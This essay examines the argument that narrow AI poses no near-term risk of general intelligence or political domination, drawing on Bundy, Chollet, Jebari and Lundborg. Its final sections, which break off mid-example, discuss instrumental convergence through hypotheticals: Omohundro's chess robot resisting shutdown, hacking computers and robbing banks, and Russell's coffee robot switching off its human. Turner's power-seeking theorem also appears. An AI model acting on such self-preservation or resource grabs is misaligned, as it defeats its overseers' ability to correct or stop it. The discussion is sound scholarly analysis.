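# Whether Narrow AI Systems Could Lead to General Intelligence and Political Domination

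## The argument from narrow AI and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people use intelligence to do, such as playing chess, driving a car or answering questions. Many of these machines are narrow systems, meaning that each works in only one domain. A standard example is a chess engine, a program that only plays chess. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers often call an AI with that ability an artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

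For decades some scientists have worried that machines might one day outthink people and push them aside. The political worry is that an AI, or people using one, might dominate a society by controlling its collective decisions in a way others cannot effectively contest. People often reply that chess engines beat every human at chess but cannot play even draughts, which uses the same board, because their makers built them only for chess. They conclude that if AI masters one domain at a time like this, a machine that schemes for political office is a very long way off.

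The argument from narrow AI conflates the claim that a chess engine will not grow into a general intelligence with the claim that AI as a whole has no near-term route to one. Hardly anybody denies the first claim, but the second is a forecast about a research field and needs its own evidence.

### Some basic terms

Older AI programs mostly ran on rules that people wrote. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. It evaluated 100 to 200 million positions a second and used rules of thumb to choose which lines to search (Shadbolt, *From So Simple a Beginning*, 2022).

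Most newer systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each layer passes numbers to the next. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

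Those edge detectors form during training and are not written by hand. An algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Developers can run the same procedure on different data and get a different system.

Reinforcement learning trains a program through reward and penalty. In a game, the reward can simply be winning, so the program can improve by playing against copies of itself, without any human games to imitate.

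A language model today is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text. It first learns to predict how a passage continues. Further training, some of it reinforcement learning, then enables it to answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Because the text covers so many subjects, one model can attempt many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it. Such a model is called general-purpose, which does not imply that it has full general intelligence.

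An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) says that today's AI agents, unlike earlier generative models, can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A chess engine is arguably an agent in a limited sense, since it picks moves in order to win. But it can only make moves on a chessboard, whereas an agent built on a language model may be able to send emails or run commands on a computer.

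### Bundy's version

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, stated the argument carefully in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He was answering people who expected a "singularity", the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had dated it to around 2045 by estimating when computers would rival people in speed and memory.

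Bundy had two objections. The first was that progress in AI depends on new algorithms and the concepts behind them, not only on speed and memory. The second, which Bundy thought more important, was that the idea of AI "exceeding" human intelligence assumes a single scale, rather like IQ, on which every animal species has a place and which AI is gradually climbing. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, Bundy pictured a space with many dimensions and many kinds of intelligence, in which AI moves in many directions at once. AI systems occupy points in this space where no animal has ever been, with very high expertise in a very small area and none elsewhere.

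Four famous systems served as the evidence:

- Deep Blue played chess better than any human and could do nothing else. It could not even move the pieces on a physical board.
- Boss, the self-driving car of the Tartan Racing team, won a 2007 competition for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It could only drive.
- Watson, another IBM machine, beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could not play chess or drive.
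- AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, 4–1 in March 2016. It could only play Go.

Bundy doubted that AI systems would soon become general, partly on technical grounds. Researchers generally agreed that general intelligence would need commonsense reasoning, where many problems remained unsolved. IBM was adapting Watson to healthcare, publishing and talking toys, but each adaptation was also narrow. A "Big Switch" could send every task to whichever narrow system can do it, but most researchers thought this inadequate because people constantly combine several mental processes on one task, which a switch does not do. Bundy had also lived through too many cycles of AI hype to expect the latest one to deliver what the earlier ones had not.

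Bundy explicitly accepted that general intelligence is possible, since science can in principle understand human cognition and that understanding would make it possible to emulate. The claim was about the pace of progress and what people would bother to build. We understand how birds fly and could keep spending more to build better imitation birds, but aeroplanes and helicopters already do the job. Bundy similarly expected a "zoo" of very different machines, each as intelligent as its task requires, rather than a race of all-purpose successors to humanity.

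On this view, the present danger is machines that are too dumb. People see a program win at Go and assume it is clever in other ways, as a human champion probably would be. They then trust such systems outside their competence. A diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover. When Bundy wrote, a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation its makers had not foreseen. Bundy wanted designers to give AI systems an internal model of their own limits, so that the systems could warn users who exceeded those limits. Bundy held that such failures threaten individuals but not humanity.

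One exception is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Reagan administration proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would destroy them within seconds, too fast for any human to check the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese. So by Bundy's own account, a narrow and stupid machine can endanger everyone if people give it enough authority. Starting a war by accident is very different from ruling a country, but the example shows that the damage a machine can do need not depend on how general it is.

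The view that intelligence has many dimensions seems right as far as it goes, and it seriously weakens the idea that AI is climbing a ladder towards us. It is less clear that it supports the reassuring conclusion. Machines could still be good at a great many things, and the view doesn't tell us how hard such machines would be to build. To matter politically, a machine might need to match people only on the few dimensions that are useful in politics.

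Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, made a similar case five years later. He described "species of narrow AI" that fill specialist niches, and said the fundamental difficulty was transferring ability from one task to another. The work that went into Deep Blue was hard to reuse, and when IBM tried to turn Watson into a physician, it ended up with assistants for routine tasks. Shadbolt thought general intelligence was unlikely "any time soon", but did not rule it out in principle. The essay lists GPT-3 among its task-specific successes, although in hindsight this language model fitted the list worst, because users could adapt it to a wide range of tasks.

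### The argument in four steps

Turned towards politics, the argument runs as follows.

1. Today's AI systems each master one domain.
2. No plausible route leads from them to general intelligence.
3. Seeking and taking political power requires general intelligence.
4. So the danger that AI will take political power is distant.

Bundy defends steps 1 and 2 at length. Step 3 is only implicit in the viewpoint, which discusses threats to humanity but never mentions political power as such. Writers who find the danger remote tend to treat it as obvious that only a general intelligence could take over, so they focus on whether one is coming. Some researchers reject a similar assumption. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) holds that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being general or reaching human level. Step 3 also fails to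 distinguish an AI that seeks power from one that helps people take it. A system with no goals of its own might still help a president or a military officer seize power.

After a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger, The New European's *Everyday Philosophy* column accepted the point about chess engines but rejected the conclusion. The columnist saw no robot rebellion in the incident, because a chess robot is "just too specific in its expertise", but predicted that adaptable machines able to act for themselves in many situations were coming anyway. The argument needs step 2 to get from step 1 to step 4.

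There is also a gap between step 2, that we cannot see how to reach general intelligence, and step 4, that reaching it will take a long time. Martin Smith, a reader who replied to Bundy, argued in *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance* that computer science might be one conceptual breakthrough away from general intelligence, and that once somebody found the right architecture, existing advances in computing power, sensors and robotics would quickly be applied to it. "Will that be tomorrow or in 10 years? No one knows." Smith offered no evidence that a single breakthrough would be enough, so the letter does not show that the danger is near, but it does show that steps 2 and 4 are separate claims.

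### Three things that "narrow" can describe

Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the word "narrow", which people use to describe a trained system, a training method and the whole field of AI. Step 2 means something different in each case.

If step 2 is about trained systems, it means that a narrow engine like Deep Blue will not turn into a general intelligence. That claim is about as safe as any in this area, because Deep Blue had no means of becoming anything but a chess engine, however many games it won.

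A training method can be broader than any one of its products. AlphaGo could only play Go, but Bundy noted in passing that DeepMind had used similar techniques to build programs for other board games. It was unclear at the time how much further the method could extend. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single procedure, yet the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine (2018), "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily," adding that games are very unusual. If "narrow" describes training methods, step 2 means that no existing method, given more data and computing power, will produce a general system. We can't check that by looking at what a single product can do. AlphaGo came out of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and so do today's language models, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain.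 The same broad family of methods that produced a Go player from Go produces systems with far wider abilities when the training data is a large part of the internet.

Another reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that Bundy had reduced all of AI to four systems that were narrow because their designers wanted them to be, and that their narrowness did not show that smart machines pose no threat. Bundy answered that design was not the whole explanation, because nobody yet knew how to build a general system, "a goal that still looks distant". This is a fair answer, but it changes step 2 from a claim about machines to a claim that researchers will not find a route to general intelligence for a long time. A list of narrow successes is weak evidence for that claim, because in 2017 the list would have looked much the same whether the route would take ten years or forty.

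The word "narrow" can shift in meaning within the argument. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls current generative models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". These models write essays, code and legal summaries, so El Louadi cannot mean that each handles one domain. The complaint is that they lack strategic awareness of their own and do not keep improving themselves without human help. Those limits would be important if real. But a chess engine is called narrow because it handles only one domain, and a reader who assumes that generative models are narrow in the same way will draw conclusions that those limits do not support.

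The leading AI systems of December 2026 are general-purpose models that attempt coding, mathematics, translation and many other tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Step 1 therefore now describes only some AI systems, such as chess engines.

*Introduction to 'Cognitive artificial intelligence'* (Bundy, Chater and Muggleton, 2023) observed that large language models could perform many open-ended language tasks, often at close to human level on some measures, but it did not revisit Bundy's 2017 argument. Bundy's earlier prediction that the areas where AI succeeds would widen, and the areas of "dumbness" would shrink without disappearing, has held up fairly well. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues still found that leading systems excelled at expert-level questions but stumbled over counting the objects in a picture. Such gaps count against calling these models full general intelligences,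 but the models are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. A defender of step 2 therefore has to explain why the route stops at systems that are already this broad.

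## Theory: can general intelligence grow out of narrow skill?

Step 2 of the argument from narrow AI is the claim that no plausible route leads from today's systems to general intelligence. Bundy defended this claim mainly by citing the field's record. Other writers argue on conceptual grounds that skill in one domain, however great, is the wrong kind of thing to grow into general intelligence. If they are right, we could dismiss the danger without experiments or forecasts.

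### The first-step fallacy

The oldest version of this argument comes from machine translation. In the 1950s researchers built mechanical dictionaries that translated texts piece by piece, and quick early progress convinced many of them that they would soon have a working translator. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

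In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted this diagnosis and found the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected trouble throughout AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

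Bar-Hillel called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". People who commit it assume that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so any improvement in a program, however trivial, brings us closer to it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus (2012) wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that climbing a hill gives you no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

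In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the common assumption that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Mitchell notes that people greeted Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards something much bigger.

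This warning about inference is correct, since a chess victory alone is no evidence that general intelligence is near. But people did eventually land on the moon. They used rockets, and watching the monkey fail would have taught no one when rockets were coming. Similarly, Simon's deadline for chess passed in 1967, and a computer beat the world champion thirty years later. Even translation, Bar-Hillel's own example, eventually succeeded. In 2021 Mitchell listed translating between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Today's translators are neural networks trained on data, and they did not grow out of the mechanical dictionaries. So it is also a mistake to infer that because one approach doesn't lead to a goal, no other approach soon will.

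GPT-3 fits poorly on Mitchell's list, as it did on Shadbolt's. Unlike Deep Blue, it was a step towards the much broader models now in use, whether or not those models lead to full general intelligence. The first-step fallacy gives us no way to tell in advance which systems will turn out to be such steps.

Dreyfus also made a stronger argument in 1965, that digital computers could never reach general intelligence. He held that human thinking depends on a vague awareness of things at the edge of attention, on telling the essential from the accidental, and on tolerating ambiguity. He argued that nobody can program these abilities, so the kinds of intelligence that need them would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the human brain.

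Step 2 needs an argument of this kind, because it would rule out the route altogether rather than only cast doubt on one attempt. But this argument has held up poorly. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, and they handle ambiguous sentences although nobody wrote rules for the ambiguity. Dreyfus may well have been right about handwritten rules, which most researchers used at the time, but in 2012 he still maintained that there was no reason to think AI was even possible.

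### Common sense as the missing piece

Dreyfus and later Mitchell named common sense as the obstacle that people keep overlooking when they see narrow AI as a first step toward general intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) believed that general intelligence was possible in principle but very far off, and wrote that research on it seemed mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier. Popular versions of the argument tend to rely on a funny example, such as the AI system that was supposed to keep a television camera on the ball during a 2020 football match but kept following a linesman's bald head.

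Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks such examples prove very little. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021), he observed that "common sense" tends to be a label for whatever people still do better than machines. If so, critics will be able to find failures of common sense until general intelligence arrives, and such failures cannot show that it is far away. He added that a machine could just as well point to chess as proof that humans lack common sense.

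This settles the case of the linesman but is less effective against Brooks, who was describing a trend. If researchers have been stuck on a problem for fifty years, that is some evidence that they won't solve it in the next ten. But this trend has changed. As a yardstick, Brooks wrote in the same essay that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That is plainly no longer true of the leading models, which write and correct software themselves. They still make odd mistakes that a critic can collect, but the critic can no longer also point to fifty years without progress.

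Häggström also questioned whether a machine needs common sense to be formidable. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a maze, and people soon notice that a box pushed into a corner will stay there forever. Researchers built a program that solved Sokoban puzzles at a superhuman level, apparently without learning this. Häggström saw no clear reason why the same could not happen with bigger tasks, so he preferred to ask what range of abilities a machine would need to take power from people. The program is a real case of great competence without an insight that seems basic to us, but Sokoban is a tiny closed world, and it would be rash to infer much about politics from it.

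### Skill and the ability to acquire it

If a chess victory doesn't count as progress towards general intelligence, we need to know what would. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher François Chollet (2019) proposed a mathematical answer. He defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. We confuse the two because they go together in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have used to learn something else. Chollet argues that we cannot make this inference about a machine, because its makers can give it skill by building in knowledge or supplying practically unlimited training data.

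In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is the average performance of the finished program in test situations.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the test demands behaviour very different from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training, even allowing for what the system knew at the start.
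- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Chollet measures this by program length: priors of 0.3 mean that access to the untrained system would shorten the description of the solution by 30 per cent.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training.

The system's intelligence is then the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks we value more.

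Suppose that systems A and B both learn an unfamiliar board game and reach the same skill, 0.8. For both, generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 0.1. A needed 200 practice games, which we can count as 0.1 of experience. B needed two million, which we can count as only 0.7 because most of those games would have added little that was new. A scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and B scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this measure A is four times as intelligent as B, although they play equally well.

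If anything, the example overstates B's score, since two million games would leave few surprises for the test and so lower the generalisation difficulty. If programmers wrote a complete winning strategy into a system C beforehand, its play would reflect only their intelligence. Its generalisation difficulty would be zero, so its score would be zero too, even if it beat both A and B.

Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought, so building a chess champion would mean building planning, memory and learning. Humans do use these abilities to play chess, but a machine can win without them, and when developers aim only at winning, they and their training algorithms will use whatever shortcut works. Chollet's extreme case is a large table that stores situations with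 a good response to each, and answers a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited data, such a table could "solve" any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

The AI system OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's 100-odd characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

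However, Chollet's conclusion is narrower than step 2, because it concerns developers who pursue skill at a task they know in advance. Chollet wanted researchers to aim at generality directly, and thought they might gradually build systems that cover the same range of tasks as people and learn at least as efficiently. In 2019 Chollet judged that existing neural networks generalised only to situations close to their training data, but allowed that methods derived from them might do better. Researchers would have to measure how well those methods generalise to find out.

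A general-purpose model trained on a large part of the internet may score poorly on Chollet's measure of intelligence even if it performs well at hundreds of tasks, because it has had an immense amount of experience. Chollet has good reasons for measuring how efficiently a system learns, but a low score would not make society any safer from a machine skilled at persuasion, planning and hacking.

### The learning algorithm and its product

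Chollet also formally distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces. In his terms, a training algorithm for games is the "intelligent system", and the finished network that plays one game is only its "skill program". However skilled the network is, he attributes the intelligence to the process that made it.

The same point came up in a public argument in 2021. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later won a Nobel prize, had written in *The Washington Post* that almost all progress in AI had concentrated on "narrow tasks" and had little to do with general intelligence. He argued that people should worry about what AI was already doing to jobs and democracy, and stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". His lecture slides from that October, *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2021), defined current AI as statistical techniques for learning narrow tasks from very large data sets.

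In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2021) objected that Acemoglu's article contained no argument for its conclusion about superintelligence. He argued that present harms don't rule out later ones, just as the wildfires climate change is already causing don't mean we can stop worrying about famine in 2100. One of his readers replied that the comparison was unfair, since future climate change is more of the same thing, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence.

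That is a good objection, and Alexander answered it and similar comments in a second post, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021). Developers who want a machine that plays Go start with a learning algorithm, which produces a Go-playing algorithm after playing itself a vast number of times. The Go-playing algorithm is narrow, as is a formula that recommends parole from a prisoner's age and offence, and Alexander agreed that no such formula will ever become superintelligent. But the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero was neither completely narrow nor completely general. It could learn games other than Go, but it could not have learned to design rockets, because it needs a game that it can play against itself. Alexander expected researchers to keep widening what such algorithms can learn, from board games to video games, to writing and art, and eventually to whole careers.

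I think the distinction between algorithm and product defeats one common form of step 2, which asks how a chess engine could ever run a country. But it doesn't establish Alexander's forecast, which extrapolates from Go to careers in a way Bar-Hillel would have recognised. Alexander's main support was an analogy with brains. A human brain looks much like a rat's, only bigger, which suggests that scaling up a working learner makes it intelligent. He admitted that AI systems needed far more practice than people, which is Chollet's complaint, and that human motivation and attention might require a conceptual advance.

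Acemoglu has since moved away from the view that AI is limited to narrow tasks, but still worries about its effects on jobs and democracy. In an interview reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu said you would need your "head in the sand" to regard current AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only produces plausible-sounding noise. Acemoglu praised its advances in coding and mathematical proof, but noted that it remains unreliable at some tasks and needs "detailed babysitting".

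### Why AlphaZero cannot become a general agent

The most careful conceptual argument on the sceptical side concerns motivation, which Alexander thought might need a new idea. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2020) argue that a specialised machine cannot turn itself into a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different kinds of situation. A dog is a fairly general agent, while a thermostat is a very specialised one. AlphaZero is better than any human at its one goal, but that skill does not make it more general.

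They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs, which are like a map, and desires, which are like destinations. Both terms are technical. A machine "desires" something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about, which requires no feelings or consciousness.

An agent can acquire new beliefs by itself because it can check them against the world. If you think it is raining, you can look out of the window. But nothing you see can make you want rain unless you already want something connected with it, such as a healthy garden. On this view, an agent can only derive a new desire from one it already has or get it from an outside influence such as a programmer.

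Jebari and Lundborg then call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. When the rabbit sees some salad, for example, this desire gives rise to the more specific desire to eat that salad. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, and from this it can derive only further desires about the board, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. It does not desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to talk people into playing. Because each derived desire is at most as productive as the one it came from, getting better at chess will never give AlphaZero a desire about anything other than chess.

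Jebari and Lundborg rule out only *spontaneous* emergence, in which a specialised agent becomes general as a by-product of its own self-improvement. They allow that people could build a general agent on purpose. They also discuss accidental emergence, in which developers make a general agent while believing it to be a specialised one. Their example is a machine with limited intelligence and the very productive desire to produce pig iron from ore, which later learns that there is ore underneath human settlements. They consider such a mistake unlikely but say they will not defend that claim. They conclude that monitoring and guiding AI development is both feasible and desirable.

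Evolution produced animals with productive desires from much simpler organisms that had none, which looks like a counterexample. Jebari and Lundborg reply that natural selection is an outside influence, a kind of slow programmer. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it first appears, because training is an outside influence too.

*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, asks where a machine gets its first desire in any domain if desires can only come from earlier ones. It answers that training puts it there. A network that developers train to play the video game StarCraft begins with random weights and no desires, and the training algorithm turns it into something that tries to win. If the training environment were complex enough, the same process might produce a general agent.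 Whether we call this change spontaneous depends on whether we count the training algorithm as part of the agent, since otherwise the change came from outside it.

I think Jebari and Lundborg are right about AlphaZero and the reply is right about AI in general. A finished chess engine with a fixed objective has no way to acquire other goals, but developers don't have to leave their systems alone. A comment under the reply raises language models like GPT-3, a case the paper handles especially poorly. These models train on text by people who pursue goals in all sorts of situations, so a model might learn to reproduce goal-directed behaviour in order to predict what they write.

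A more mundane possibility is that someone gives an agent built on a language model a plain instruction, such as "increase our sales". A disposition to carry out that instruction would be productive by Jebari and Lundborg's own definition, since it can direct behaviour in a great many situations. The disposition would come from outside the agent, as they require, and the instruction takes a few seconds to type, though the agent may not act on it reliably. Their argument also has little bearing on general *intelligence*, because a model could be capable across many subjects and still have no goals of its own. Step 2 is about that kind of breadth.

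### Is there a line between narrow and general?

Alexander called the distinction between "narrow" and "general", which everyone so far has assumed, "a spook", possibly useful as terminology but confusing for anyone who takes it too literally. People imagine a boring algorithm that does one task and a marvellous intelligence that can do anything, and they conclude that getting from one to the other must take a stroke of genius. *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) goes further and denies that narrow and general AI can be told apart at all.

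If that denial is correct, it undermines both the warning that general intelligence is about to arrive and the reassurance that a gap separates narrow systems from general ones. Step 2 would fail because there would be no general intelligence for it to describe, and anyone worried about political power would have to ask directly what particular systems can do.

We probably don't need to go that far. Narrow and general systems still differ even if the boundary between them is blurred, and any account that treats Deep Blue and a current general-purpose model as equally narrow loses a useful distinction.

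Chollet more usefully treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks. Human intelligence is also limited to such a range. We can find fairly good short routes around a map of towns almost at a glance, but when asked for the longest route, we do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Physical fitness is limited in a similar way, since a very fit person can run, swim and climb but would die at once on the surface of Venus. So "general" has to mean general over the tasks that matter to people, and a system can cover more or fewer of them.

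This is compatible with Mitchell, who listed belief in a continuum from narrow to general intelligence as a fallacy. Systems can differ by degrees in how general they are even if not every improvement at chess makes a system more general. Deep Blue's successors, for example, became much stronger players without becoming any more general.

### What theory alone can establish

Conceptual argument is enough to show that a finished chess engine will stay a chess engine.

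By contrast, showing from theory that a training method can never produce general intelligence would require a premise about what the method can learn from *any* data, however broad. Dreyfus tried to supply one for digital computers as a whole, but it did not hold up. Mitchell was more cautious, describing it as a matter of debate whether larger networks and more data would bring real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. Resolving that debate requires experiments rather than definitions. Researchers have to train systems on one set of tasks, test them on others that neither the systems nor their developers have seen, and find out whether broader training lets the systems handle a broader range of new tasks.

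Theory is no better at predicting when general intelligence will arrive, whether the people using it are worried or sceptical. When a reader asked for a convincing argument that it could arrive within about fifty years, Alexander conceded that no argument would satisfy a court. Alexander started with a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2100, called this "the stupidest possible prior", and looked to trends in computing and expert opinion for reasons to change it.

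## Theory: would an intelligent machine seek power?

Under step 3 of the argument from narrow AI, a machine needs general intelligence to take political power, but a machine could have general intelligence and never try to take power. If intelligent machines had no tendency to seek power, the danger from the machines themselves would be remote however soon they arrived, and we would only have to worry about the people using them.

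### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". A machine designed by engineers does not have this history. Pinker also expects that any machine would be helpless without human cooperation, but that concerns whether it could take power, not whether it would want to.

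Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

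Elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without a drive to dominate, since the two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent and only one of them fights for rank. But a creature can take control of something without any such drive, as a farmer does when he drains a marsh with no wish to dominate the frogs that live there.

### Power as a means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) had already started from Pinker's premise that intelligence and motivation are separate, and reached a much more worrying conclusion. His version of this premise, the "orthogonality thesis", is that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent it is. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

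Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better and acquiring resources. The pi machine can calculate more digits if it has more computers and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. Bostrom avoids calling this a "drive" because people reliably file their tax returns, yet nobody thinks they have a drive to do it.

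Steve Omohundro, whose work Bostrom was developing, had used a chess robot as his main example. In a 2008 talk to AI researchers, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he warned that even a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the reasoning. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, and it can't win any more if someone unplugs it. Extra computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts, because then it would play less chess.

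Omohundro (2016) put the argument into a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. The argument assumes that the robot acts in the world and has some ability to predict the effects of its actions. Omohundro also says that the drives operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and nothing in the robot's goal counts against theft or murder.

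LeCun attacked that last condition in a public exchange after his article, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human interferes. Russell stressed that nobody had built hatred or a survival instinct into the robot.

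LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He also argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to stay on once it has delivered it. Zador added that killing people is rarely the best plan for a robot that is not all-powerful, because other people will retaliate.

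Zador's point limits the argument, since Russell's robot loses nothing by pressing a button. LeCun's point about the coffee is weaker. Bostrom had considered a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there were 32 and acquiring resources for further checks, as long as nothing else served its goal better.

Both sides used Facebook as evidence about safeguards. LeCun argued that people can correct a bad objective, since the company had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the problems this caused. Russell answered that a capable company had still given a powerful system the wrong objective. Both are right about Facebook, but its system could not resist the correction. Omohundro expects an agent to resist if it understands what a change to its goal would mean.

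The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in the same exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. The researcher Alexander Turner later assessed the exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* and thought that "confusion hangs thick in the air". In Turner's view, both sides should have specified an environment and argued about how likely seeking power is to be the best policy there, or how likely a machine is to learn to do it.

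### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner had already worked on the first of these probabilities. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function R gives every state a number. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

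They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they take many possible reward functions and average how well the agent could do from s under each:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

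In a simple example, a machine is at a fork. The left path leads to room A, where the machine stays forever. The right path leads to a hallway, from which the machine can enter room B or room C and stay there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

- In room A, the machine receives A's reward at every step. The average of one such random number is 1/2, so its power there is 1/2.
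- In the hallway, it can choose the better of B and C. The average of the larger of two such numbers is 2/3, so its power there is 2/3.

A very patient machine will spend almost all its time in the room it ends up in, so the hallway's reward hardly matters and it heads for the best room. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. (The hallway's power is also 2/3, but only by coincidence. The probability would be the same for any continuous distribution, whereas the power would change.) At γ = 0 only the next step counts, so the machine compares room A with the hallway, and each path is optimal half the time.

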